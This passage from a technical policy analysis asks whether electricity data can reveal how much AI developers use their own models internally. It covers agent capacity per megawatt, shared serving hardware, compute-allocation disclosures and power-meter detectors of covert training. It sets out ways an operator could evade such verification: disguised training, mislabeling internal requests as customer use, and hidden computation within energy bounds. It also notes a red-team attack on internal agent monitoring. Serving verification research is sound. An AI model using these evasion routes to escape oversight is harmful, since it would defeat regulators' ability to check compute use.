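The equipment no longer helps outsiders much in telling inference from training either. Converge Digest reported in February 2026 that Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle have been installing GB300 racks for coding assistants and other agents. In 2025, Ko and Zhu left inference out of their model of grid disturbances as intermittent, small and hosted on separate low-power infrastructure, which was reasonable for their purpose but is now out of date. Mughees and colleagues now describe the power needs of training and inference as comparable. Bashir and colleagues still put inference at a minority of the energy that AI computing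 uses, though part of the disagreement may be about whether rollouts count as inference.

### How many agents fit in 10 MW

A published benchmark indicates roughly how much internal work a modest site could support. AA-AgentPerf, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can serve at once while delivering answers to each at a required speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's GB300 racks supported 61,400 agents per megawatt when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, 10 MW would support 614,000 agents.

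The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Each agent gets the benchmark's slowest service. Artificial Analysis sets targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, and the count is probably for 20, where it would be highest.
- Requests resemble those in the test, which run from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000, according to NVIDIA. Between requests, agents use simulated software tools with a median delay of one second. Real agents often wait minutes for a program to finish, which would leave room for more of them.
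- The developer's model needs about as much computation per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro. A larger model would support fewer agents.
- Every chip is fully occupied, and performance scales evenly from the test system to about 150 racks.
- The 10 MW covers computing equipment only. Cooling and electrical losses would add another 10 to 20%.
- The power figure holds in practice. The benchmark also gives 57.5 agents per GPU, which implies only 0.94 kW for each GPU. A Vera Rubin rack draws about 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU, so this looks low. If the real figure for GB300 were twice as high, the count would halve.

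The choice of chip matters even more. On the older H200, the same benchmark gives 2,600 agents per megawatt, or 26,000 on 10 MW.

At the benchmark's rates, the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would need about 0.5 MW of GB300s or 11.5 MW of H200s. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because Anthropic's models and agents differ from those in the test, and evaluations and rollouts would add to them. Even 11.5 MW is within the range of a single ordinary inference site and is about a tenth of the 100 MW in the training example.

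### When inference keeps time

Some inference has a regular rhythm. The clearest case is bulk work that nobody is waiting for, such as running a model through thousands of test questions. Vercellino and colleagues tested this offline inference by giving a server all its prompts at once. Power rose sharply, then held steady or declined, and the job ended after 10 to 85 seconds. A script that submits one batch after another would repeat this pattern.

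The pattern would reach a facility meter at full strength only if many servers started their batches together. If each server took its next batch when it was ready, the square-root rule would apply again. Batch length also matters. Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would miss a repeating 30-second batch but could mistake a series of very short batches for training.

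Servers that only read prompts are a second possible source of rhythm. When one server both reads prompts (prefill) and writes answers (decode), a long prompt can delay everyone else's next token. *DualScale* (2026) describes the common solution, which is to use separate groups of servers for prefill and decode. After a prefill server reads a prompt, it sends its working data to a decode server. When prompts are always waiting, the prefill servers keep alternating between heavy computation and data transfer, much as training chips do.

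This arrangement suits work with long prompts and short answers, which is common. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyses requests from a large production service, where the typical prompt was about 70 times as long as the answer. Nvidia recommends separate servers once the ratio passes 8 to 1. They are also likely to suit coding agents, which reread long files and histories. But prompts vary in length, so the cycle on a prefill server would tend to vary too, and different servers would fall out of sync unless a scheduler kept them together.

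Kimpson and colleagues tested how easily regular inference could pass for training by simulating a service whose load rose and fell by 50% about once a second, as it might if a program sent requests in pulses. All three of their classification methods labelled it as training at least 97% of the time, which shows that the methods respond to a regular schedule, whatever computation produces it. The load was artificial and the researchers haven't yet checked their inference model against real power traces, so the result doesn't show how often inference would be mistaken for training in practice.

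A regular schedule is more likely in a developer's own work than in customer serving. Customers send requests when they like, but a developer's test program or reinforcement-learning system can launch thousands at the same moment. If the system also waits for the slowest rollout before it updates the model and launches the next wave, all the inference servers will get busy and go quiet together. A developer could easily avoid this by staggering the launches, because the tests and rollouts don't depend on one another.

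## Why internal use is hard to separate from customer serving

A developer can use one copy of a model to answer a customer's coding agent and an employee's at the same time. The serving software puts both requests in one batch, and a power meter measures only their combined power use.

Internal use is hard to separate from customer serving because staff and customers can share a model, chips and serving software. Requests from both groups then leave matching physical traces on the shared machines, so only account records show which requests came from staff. Each of these claims is broadly right but has exceptions, and those exceptions give outsiders their best chance of measuring internal use.

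### Separate machines

Staff and customers don't always share machines. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, describes a common arrangement with three clusters. One updates the model's parameters, another next to it generates rollouts, and a third serves customers. A different team usually runs the serving cluster, which may be in a different data centre.

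An outsider who knew that a building held only a rollout cluster could measure internal inference directly from the building's meter. But developers rarely publish what each building does, and inspecting the equipment would reveal little, since rollouts run on the same kinds of accelerators as customer requests. They also tend to run on the same software. Gao and colleagues note that research and serving teams often develop one inference engine together, because both need to generate text quickly.

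Developers have published much less about where their staff's coding agents run. When staff and customers use the same model, the simplest arrangement would be to send both groups' requests to the same servers, because a larger pool of requests keeps the chips busier.

### Differences in the work

Staff often use versions of a model that customers can't get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that have permission to change experimental code or start training runs. These differences hardly affect power use. A helpful-only version normally has the same size and structure as the public one, with different parameter values, so the chips do the same amount of arithmetic per token. These permissions are settings in the software around the model, so they don't change that arithmetic either.

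An unreleased model may also be larger than any public one, so each token would take more chips or more time. But a power meter does not measure tokens, and a busy accelerator draws roughly the same power whichever model it runs.

Customer requests also pass through additional models that check for misuse, a step that staff requests might skip. However, developers monitor their own agents too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

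Internal agents may work on a single task for much longer than a typical customer's agent. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their agents usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a human steering them. The hardware doesn't show this, because an agent that works for six hours doesn't occupy a chip for all that time. It sends a request, receives the model's next action, runs a program or opens a file, and sends another request with the result added. The serving system handles the task as a long series of short requests, which may go to different servers.

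Long tasks shift the chips' work toward reading prompts, because each request includes the history of the task so far. In Gao and colleagues' tests of reinforcement learning with two small models, prompts made up 77% and 86% of all tokens. But customers' coding agents also build up long histories, so a site that spends most of its time reading prompts could be doing internal work or serving customers.

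The time of day might be more informative. Agents can work through the night, so a heavy load at 4 a.m. could suggest internal use. But an outsider would need to know how much customer demand to expect at that hour, including demand from other time zones and from bulk jobs that nobody is waiting for. Developers also try to fill their quiet hours with customer demand. Alderson (2026) reports in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that Anthropic made usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more heavily against subscribers' limits, to move demand to times when it had spare capacity. The more this works, the flatter customer demand becomes, and the less an outsider can infer from a heavy load at night.

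### One reading, many possible splits

The outsider's difficulty is what statisticians call an identification problem: several different explanations fit the same data equally well. For a site's electricity use in a given hour,

P = S + I + E

where P is the power the meter records, S is the power used for customer serving, I is the power used for internal inference, and E is everything else. E includes training, small experiments, idle chips, cooling and any machines that belong to other companies. The outsider measures P and wants to know I.

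Suppose the meter at one site reads 200 MW. Here are three ways to produce that reading, in megawatts:

| Use of the site | Customer serving (S) | Internal inference (I) | Everything else (E) | Meter reading (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular public service | 150 | 20 | 30 | 200 |
| Mostly the developer's own agents | 20 | 150 | 30 | 200 |
| Mostly training | 50 | 30 | 120 | 200 |

An outsider might be able to rule out training by finding no sign of a synchronized job. Suppose they also know from the building's design that everything other than inference takes 30 MW of the site's 200 MW. Customer serving and internal inference then total 170 MW, but internal inference could be any share of that, from none to all. Fluctuations in the power draw don't help separate the two, because many independent copies of a model produce a smooth total whoever is using them.

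Other information can narrow the range. If the outsider could show that customers use at least 100 MW, internal inference could take no more than 70 MW. That still leaves room for a great deal of internal work, since by the previous section's estimate, Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents would need only 0.5 to 11.5 MW. Customer demand could easily change by that much from one day to the next.

Taking more readings doesn't solve the problem by itself. A day of hourly readings gives 24 equations, but each hour has its own S, I and E, so there are 72 unknowns. The outsider has to add assumptions about how the three change over time. For example, they could assume that customer serving follows a known daily curve while the rest of the load stays constant. They could then estimate S from the size of the daily rise and fall. The constant part would be I and E together, so they would still need a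 separate estimate of E to find I.

Epoch AI has estimated how many AI chips the largest cloud companies own, but it can't say which use is the largest: renting chips to cloud customers, running the companies' own AI labs, or other internal work. Its best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total.

Some sites run work for several developers. Willison (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX says that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting capacity across Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A meter on Colossus II would measure SpaceX's training together with whatever Anthropic was doing there. Smaller deals may be harder to spot. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* (2026) draws on conversations with brokers who arrange them.

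### Machines that change jobs overnight

Customer demand rises and falls over the day, but a developer pays for its chips around the clock, so it has a strong incentive to find other work for them at night. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described doing this in early 2025, in an account of its serving system that the cloud company Atlas Cloud reposted. During the day, it ran its inference service on all its nodes (servers with eight GPUs each). At night, it served customers from fewer nodes and used the rest for research and training. The service was small by current standards, averaging about 227 nodes, or 1,800 GPUs, over the day it reported.

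More recent accounts describe similar practices elsewhere. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). *DynaTrain* (2026), a paper on resizing training jobs while they run, describes clusters that reserve many GPUs for inference at peak times and release them in quieter hours. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, lists developers that generate rollouts on whatever machines are free. DeepSeek-V4's rollout service gives up its chips when more urgent work needs them, and the developers of Kimi, a Chinese model family, expand rollouts onto idle nodes.

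If machines freed from customer serving are used for training, an outsider may notice because a large synchronized job has a distinctive pattern. Moving them to rollouts or coding agents is harder to notice because it replaces one kind of inference with another.

Internal inference can rise when customer demand falls, which breaks the assumption that everything except customer serving stays constant. Suppose that on a 200 MW site, customers use 120 MW in the afternoon and 40 MW at night, internal inference uses 30 MW in the afternoon, and everything else takes a steady 50 MW. At night, the developer uses 60 MW of the 80 MW that customers no longer need for its own agents and rollouts. Internal inference rises to 90 MW, and the site draws 180 MW, compared with 200 MW in the afternoon.

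The meter shows a dip of only 20 MW, although customer serving fell by 80 MW. An outsider who knows that night-time demand is a third of the afternoon peak, and assumes that other uses stay constant, would conclude that customers use 30 MW in the afternoon and 10 MW at night, a quarter of the true figures. In general, if the developer reuses a fraction k of the freed capacity, both the dip and the outsider's estimate of customer serving shrink to 1 − k of their true size. If the developer reuses all of the freed capacity, the meter shows no dip and the estimate is zero.

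In this example, the outsider would overestimate the developer's own use. They would put all uses other than customer serving at 170 MW, when the true figure was 80 MW in the afternoon and 140 MW at night. Moving machines around can therefore make a developer's own use look larger than it is, as well as hide what the developer is doing.

### Sharing a single chip

DeepSeek moved whole servers between jobs, which works when demand changes over hours. But customer demand also jumps from one second to the next, and Gao and colleagues found that reloading a model onto a GPU takes tens of seconds, too long for customers to wait. Their system, ROSE, therefore keeps a customer model and a rollout model on the same GPU. When customer requests surge, ROSE shifts memory and computing time from rollouts to the customer model within moments.

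This works because a rollout can pause for several seconds without holding up the training run, which usually has to wait for a few slow rollouts anyway, whereas a customer notices a delay of a fraction of a second. In tests with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, using 16 to 64 serving GPUs, Gao and colleagues raised training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times compared with systems that had a fixed set of GPUs, while still meeting speed targets for customer requests.

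*ModelLess* (2026) instead keeps only one model on a group of chips at a time. Its developers argue that a second large model would take up memory that the first needs for customers' conversations. When customers don't need the serving chips, the chips run rollouts or bulk inference, and switching them back takes seconds.

It isn't clear how much spare capacity frontier developers have for internal use. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real customer traffic on eight GPUs, which used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average, but the model was small. In April 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with customer demand. A developer that short of chips would have little to spare in the daytime, although it might still have some at night.

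Where developers share chips this closely, a chip may spend part of one second on a customer's answer and the rest on an internal rollout. An outsider then can't count the accelerators doing internal work, even if they know which buildings, racks or chips serve customers.

### When customer demand grows

Growth in customer demand causes a similar problem over weeks and months. If a site has spare capacity, a rise in internal use can look like part of that growth. Suppose the site's load climbs from 150 to 190 MW after a popular product launch. Customers might account for all 40 MW of the increase, or for 25 MW while the developer's agents use the other 15 MW.

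Once the site is full, a developer that gives more chips to its own agents has fewer left for customers, and the total on the meter stays the same. Customers may notice slower answers or tighter usage limits, which in principle is a useful sign of growing internal use. But rapidly rising demand was a simpler explanation for the limits Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, and an outsider would need good figures for that demand to detect any additional effect of internal use.

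Developers also have plenty of their own work that could move onto serving machines. Customer serving accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

### Where the categories run together

So far, each megawatt has belonged clearly to customers, to internal inference or to something else, even if an outsider couldn't tell which. In practice, some work is hard to classify even with full access to the records. Dean and Larsen set out definitions for their proposed verified compute allocation disclosure, a developer's report of how it used its computing capacity, checked by an outside auditor. "Capabilities" here means anything that helps to make models more powerful. The shares come from their example of a published disclosure:

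| Category | What it covers | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answers through websites, apps and customers' own software | 19% |
| Customer traffic trained on | Customer inference that later feeds into better models, directly or after paraphrasing | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Internal inference | Evaluations, internal coding agents and rollouts | Not shown separately |
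| Capabilities R&D | All research and development not in the next category | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research and development that does little to make models more powerful | 4% |
| Idle | Spare machines, downtime, and new racks not yet in use | 7% |

The percentages are illustrative and don't describe any company. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly and say they are "not very confident" in any particular detail.

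Internal inference has no share of its own in the example because Dean and Larsen divide it by purpose. A coding agent that helps design a more powerful model counts as capabilities research, along with the training run for that model. This suits their aim of measuring and limiting work that advances capabilities. But readers couldn't tell from the published figures how heavily a developer uses its own models, even if every number were accurate.

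A developer may not choose a customer conversation as training data until weeks after it takes place, so no measurement made at the time of a request could pick out the traffic that will be used for training. Dean and Larsen count this traffic as capabilities research in their example, which brings the total for that purpose to 66%.

A developer's researchers can also do internal work through its public product. If an engineer uses an ordinary customer account to get help with training code, the work would look like a customer's in the account records that normally distinguish the two. To tell that it was internal, someone would have to read the request or find out who was behind the account. Developers sometimes promise customers that they won't keep the text of their requests, and in those cases Dean and Larsen's proposed log contains no transcripts.

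A developer's researchers could also use a rival's model. The computation would then run in the rival's data centre and correctly count as customer serving, but it would still speed up the first developer's research. Even perfect measurements of the first developer's sites would not include it.

Charnock and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining internal deployment by task. Their definition covers any model that a developer uses to do AI research, generate training data, test safety or maintain its core systems, even if the public can use the same model. This is probably closer to what regulators care about than a definition based on who has access, but it is harder to check because someone has to find out what each request was for.

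Whether rollouts count as training or inference affects the totals most. In Gao and colleagues' tests, generating rollouts took more than 70% of the time in each round of reinforcement learning, so counting them as inference could make a developer's internal inference appear several times larger.

### Checking a delay in internal use

The distinction between internal and customer use would matter most under a rule that restricts only one of them. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suggest that companies should be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next.

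Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that to verify such a delay, an inspector would have to confirm that no internal workload was running a restricted model, which requires telling internal workloads from external ones. The inspector would also have to check that the developer wasn't doing its research through its own public product or another company's model, and that it had no hidden computers. Lifland has medium confidence in the overall argument, but all of these steps seem necessary.

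A delay on all use of a new model might be easier to check than a delay on internal use alone. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, LessWrong, 2026) distinguishes the two, calling delays that also cover external use "uniform". Under a uniform delay, any ordinary use of the new model would break the rule, so an inspector wouldn't have to work out who was using it. The inspector would still need some way to tell which model was running, and customers would also have to wait for the new model.

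Lifland and colleagues also propose that companies devote a minimum share of their computing to customers, for example 70%. Such a rule would give developers a reason to make internal use look like customer use. If power use tracked computing exactly, the minimum would be 140 MW on the 200 MW site. A developer that moved some of its research onto ordinary customer accounts could count that research toward the 140 MW, and the meter reading would not change. Lifland and colleagues would rely on outside auditors with extensive access inside the companies to check the shares.

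## What electricity data could reveal

Electricity records for a data centre range from grid-connection requests, filed years before the site opens, to meter readings taken several times a second. Infrequent records show the site's size or total power use. Only rapid readings can show the regular rise and fall in power use during training, and they are the hardest to get, because grid companies hold them or nobody has installed the meters yet.

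| Source | How often it gives a reading | Who holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and grid-connection requests | Once per project, with revisions | Local authorities, utilities and grid operators; partly public | Planned capacity |
| Satellite and aerial images | Days to months apart | Anyone who buys them, and states with their own satellites | Built capacity |
| Thermal images | One moment per pass | Satellite companies and states | Roughly, whether a site is running |
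| Utility bills | Monthly | The utility and its customer | Total use |
| Interval meters | Every 15 to 60 minutes | The utility and its customer | Total use and its daily shape |
| Grid control-room readings | About once a second | Utilities and grid operators | Quick changes, including ones that several sites share |
| Fault recorders | Nearly 1,000 times a second, but only briefly | Owners of transmission lines | A site's response to a grid fault |
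| Dedicated facility meter | At least twice a second, all the time | Whoever installs it | The rhythm of training |

None of these instruments records who asked for a computation, so electricity data can bear on internal inference only indirectly.

### Plans, buildings and heat

Anyone who wants to connect a large data centre must first tell a utility or grid operator how much power it will need. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the demand under study by the Texas grid operator rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in eleven months. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines account for more than 80% of the requests, and 80 projects each expect to need over 1 GW. Many of the proposed sites may never open. Mughees and colleagues note that European grid operators report more and more speculative applications, which can tie up scarce capacity. A request gives a rough upper limit on a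 site's future power use but usually reveals little about what the site will use the power for.

Utilities may soon ask about that too. In its May 2026 alert about computing loads, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the grid reliability body NERC asks grid planners to find out what each large computing site is for, such as ordinary computing, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages for sites that do several. It also wants planners to review a site again if the owner repurposes it for a significantly different application. Utilities had to report on their response by August 3 but face no penalty for doing nothing. NERC plans to write binding standards by the end of 2026, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, and they could take effect in 2027 if the federal energy regulator approves them.

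The site's owner would supply the percentages, and inference is a single category. If a site's inference shifted from customers to staff, the percentages the owner declares would not have to change.

Once construction starts, satellites can follow it. Commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre, which Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect to be enough to identify specialised cooling units and movements of computing equipment. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses images to confirm that an address is a large data centre and to measure its floor area, and then predicts the site's power capacity from that area. The images can be out of date and may not show new buildings. Floor area is also only a rough guide to power capacity, because a rack of the newest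 AI chips draws many times as much power as a rack of ordinary servers.

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, so an infrared satellite image gives a rough estimate of the site's power use at the moment it was taken. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites. A single image can show that a site is running, but not how its load changes through the day or from second to second.

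A data centre's heat can also be hard to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a seabed cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips, drawing 150 to 200 MW, and concludes that thermal imaging would probably not detect it except in shallow, calm water. Its construction would be much easier to spot, because it would need a specialised shipyard and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which carry tracking transponders. Teague and colleagues think a state is more likely to hide a data centre on land, partly because network equipment in a large cluster needs constant repair by hand.

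When a developer moves chips from serving customers to running its own agents, it builds nothing new and the chips give off about as much heat as before. Images are therefore most useful for finding out that a site exists.

### Bills and interval meters

An electricity bill gives one total for the month. A site that draws a steady 200 MW uses 144 GWh in 30 days, and so does a site that draws 250 MW for half of each day and 150 MW for the other half. An interval meter would show the difference, as well as the daily peak that customer serving tends to produce.

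Utilities hold both kinds of record. A regulator may be able to demand them, but a foreign state would need other means, such as the espionage and grid-monitoring devices that Wasil and colleagues mention. Neither record is complete if a site has its own generators, because power made on site may never pass through the utility's meter.

Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suggested that the official growth figures were too high. Similarly, a developer's power bill could reveal that it had understated its total computing. It would not reveal that the developer had reported some of its internal use as customer serving, because the total would be the same.

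### Instruments the grid already has

Grid control rooms receive readings from substations about once a second, through a system called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). This is too slow to follow a training cycle that also lasts about a second. But *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these readings to find slower swings in power demand that several sites share because they are working on the same job.

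Their method first subtracts each substation's average over the past 30 seconds, which removes gradual changes such as the morning rise in demand. It then measures how closely the remaining fluctuations at different substations move together. The result is a single number, the Synchronization Index, which is the share of all the movement that one common pattern can account for. (In mathematical terms, it is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.) If N substations vary equally and each pair has correlation ρ, then

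index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With three substations, the index is 0.33 if their loads are unrelated, 0.67 if the loads have a correlation of 0.5, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. An alarm sounds when the index has been high enough for long enough, and the same calculation shows which substations contributed most.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested this on a real-time simulation of a standard power-grid model with three AI data centres. The method separated synchronised periods from normal ones much better than chance. But it assumes the shared swings last about 10 to 30 seconds and works less well on shorter ones, including those from the usual training cycle. It would probably also miss a run whose sites drift out of step, as they can in low-communication training.

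Independent copies of a finished model should hardly affect the index. Three campuses would score about 0.33 whether they were full of a developer's own agents or customer requests.

Fault recorders sample much faster but may save very little data. NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-002-2*, an older rule, requires at least 16 samples per cycle of the alternating current, or 960 a second on a 60 Hz grid. The recorder saves data only when something such as a voltage drop triggers it, and a record can be as short as 30 cycles, or half a second, which is shorter than a typical training step.

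In its 2026 alert, NERC asked transmission owners to install recorders at computing sites and have them also record continuously at a lower resolution. It left the sampling rate and storage time to be decided for each site. A utility that took a few readings a second and kept them could be able to detect training, even though it had installed the recorders to study grid disturbances.

### A meter that looks for training

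Kimpson and colleagues designed their October 2026 detector for an inspector who doesn't trust the operator. The operator declares that a site is running inference, and the inspector uses an independent power meter to check whether a large training run has taken its place.

The main difficulty is that a training run's rhythm drifts as its hardware slows down and recovers, so a test for a strong signal at one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where signals also drift.

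Their method cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame, it works out how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the best path through the frames, one that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping about:

score = (total contrast along the path − total distance moved) / number of frames

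Contrast measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the chosen frequency stands out from the others in its frame. Distance is the number of steps the path takes up or down in frequency. A training cycle whose frequency drifts scores highly because the path can follow it. Inference has no lasting peak, so its best path only connects random fluctuations. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

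Kimpson and colleagues set the detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of recordings without a large training run. It found every undisguised run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% at the largest drift tested, always within four percentage points of the best result any test could achieve. A standard fixed-frequency test found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The new detector also found every run when training used as little as a fifth of the site's AI power, so it could be useful at sites that do several things at once.

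The meter needs only to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate falls to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second also lowers the rate, to 32%, because each reading then covers about one cycle and the highs and lows cancel out. A 15-minute interval meter averages over roughly 900 cycles.

#### Watching for a whole day

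A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so testing each one separately with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site without a large run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one, they estimate p, the probability that such a site would score at least as high, and convert it to 1/(2√p). The inspector multiplies these values together and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000.

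At an innocent site, the multiplier averages about 1, so the product rarely gets high enough to set off the alarm. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.7, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The smallest p the test can assign is about 1 in 5,000, which gives a multiplier of 35. Two such windows in a row are enough to set off the alarm, so an obvious run could be flagged within ten minutes. In simulations, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 innocent sites over a day.

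Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and at 43 of those settings the detector still caught at least 95% of windows. A further variant hid the most, 73% of five-minute windows. Over a day, the combined test caught 87% of runs that used this variant, and longer observation would have caught almost none of the remaining 13%.

In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same quality, and retuning the training settings reduced the increase only to 81%. If a run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 accelerators needed 93% more computation, it would take over seven months instead of just under four. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

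#### What the detector can't settle

All the power traces in these tests are simulated, and only the training model is based on published measurements. The detector covers a limited range of frequencies, and some reported swings in training power fall outside it. Power smoothing could weaken the signal before it reaches the meter, and a large enough battery could remove it.

Some things other than training could set off the alarm, including inference on a regular schedule. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a cycle that repeated about 0.3 to 0.45 times a second and came from the chip's power management. They suggest that inspectors keep a list of such signals for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to inspect a site, but it wouldn't prove that training took place.

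The detector distinguishes training from inference, so it can't separate internal inference from customer serving. To do that, researchers would need to find a rhythm in electricity use that staff requests produce and customer requests don't. The detector can still help when it finds no sign of training, because a large training run is then less likely and fewer explanations remain for the site's load.

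### How much computation an energy total can hide

Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the number of arithmetic operations a site performs from its total energy use, though they warn that the estimate may catch only large violations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures how rough such an estimate is when the operator is trying to hide something.

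The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the values in the data, the chip's voltage and other details that a power meter can't show. On an Nvidia A100, 16-bit arithmetic used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Across all the formats Kimpson and colleagues tested, the most energy-intensive operation used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. The same energy reading can therefore fit a small amount of energy-intensive work or a larger amount of less intensive work.

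They express the room this leaves for hidden work as a ratio, β (beta):

β = the most hidden computation the energy reading can't rule out / the most declared-format computation the machine could do in that time

If β is 0, the reading rules out any hidden work. If β is 1, the operator could have hidden as much work as the whole machine can do in the period at the declared number format.

Hidden work has to fit within the energy that the inspector can't account for, and also within the machine time that the declared work leaves free. Suppose the declared work uses a fraction h of the machine's capacity. With the A100 measurements, β is then the smaller of these two limits:

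- energy: 2.14h + 0.26
- time: 2 × (1 − h)

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power a chip uses apart from its arithmetic. The time limit falls with h, because a busier machine has less time left for hidden work. It includes a factor of 2 because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the hidden work might use 8-bit. The limits meet at h = 0.42, where β reaches its worst case of 1.16.

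That figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may not be possible. Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs on a real chip. Both jobs in a pair did the same declared work and used the same total energy, but one also did extra work, which reached 41% of the chip's capacity. So with a power meter and a check on the declared number format, the worst-case β is between 0.41 and 1.16.

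Further checks and assumptions bring the upper limit down. Each row in this table keeps everything from the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The inspector re-ran the declared work on trusted chips to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two language-model workloads they measured | 0.071 |
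| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead power falls in a narrower range | 0.059 |

The fall in β to 0.34 depends on knowing how fast the operator's chips ran, because speed affects energy use. Without that information, re-running the work leaves β at about 1, and inspectors have no deployable way to determine the speed from outside the chip. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed, rather than measured, how well energy figures from the inspector's chips would apply to a different type of chip. They took all their measurements on one GPU model, testing one chip at a time and reading the chip's own energy counter.

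Even the lowest figure, 0.059, leaves room for a lot of internal inference. If it applied to a whole 200 MW site, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim, hidden work could use about 6% of the site's capacity, or roughly 12 MW. That is about equal to the highest earlier estimate for the agents on Anthropic's main internal platform.

A developer might not need to hide any computation, however. β measures work missing from the developer's declaration. If the developer declares all its inference but labels staff requests as customer requests, the declared total is correct and matches the energy reading, so even a perfect meter with a β of 0 would not detect the mislabeling.

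### Testing an order to stop internal use

Electricity data may be more useful for showing a change in internal use than for measuring its level. Suppose a government orders a developer to stop all internal use of a model at noon one day. An outsider has meter readings from one of the developer's sites, which draws 200 MW. Serving customers uses 100 MW, internal inference with the restricted model 50 MW, and everything else 50 MW.

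If the developer obeys and leaves the freed chips idle, the load should drop, though by less than 50 MW. Mughees and colleagues put idle power at 20 to 25% of the full load, so the drop would be about 38 to 40 MW. But the developer has other options, and several produce the same reading:

| What the developer does | Reading after the order |
|---|---|
| Obeys and leaves the chips idle | About 160 MW |
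| Obeys and gives the chips to customers | About 200 MW |
| Obeys and runs a different model for its staff | About 200 MW |
| Obeys and starts a training run | About 200 MW, perhaps with a new rhythm |
| Ignores the order | About 200 MW |
| Ignores the order and pauses other work | About 160 MW |

A developer short of chips is unlikely to leave them idle. If other work refilled 85% of the freed capacity, as it did at OpenAI after the Astra restrictions, 7.5 MW of chips would stay idle and the electricity reading would drop by only about 6 MW, or 3%.

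#### When a fall is informative

An electricity reading is informative only if obedient and disobedient developers would tend to produce different readings. Suppose an outsider initially considers obedience and disobedience equally likely. Suppose also, with percentages chosen only for illustration, that an obedient developer would leave its chips idle 10% of the time, and that a disobedient one would show a similar fall in electricity use 2% of the time, by coincidence or because it had paused other work.

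A steady reading would then provide almost no evidence either way. It would occur 90% of the time if the developer obeyed and 98% of the time if it disobeyed, so the probability of disobedience would rise only from 50% to 52%. A fall would be rarer but much more informative, raising the probability of obedience from 50% to 83%. A developer could fake a fall by pausing other work, but it would lose the use of those chips for as long as it did so.

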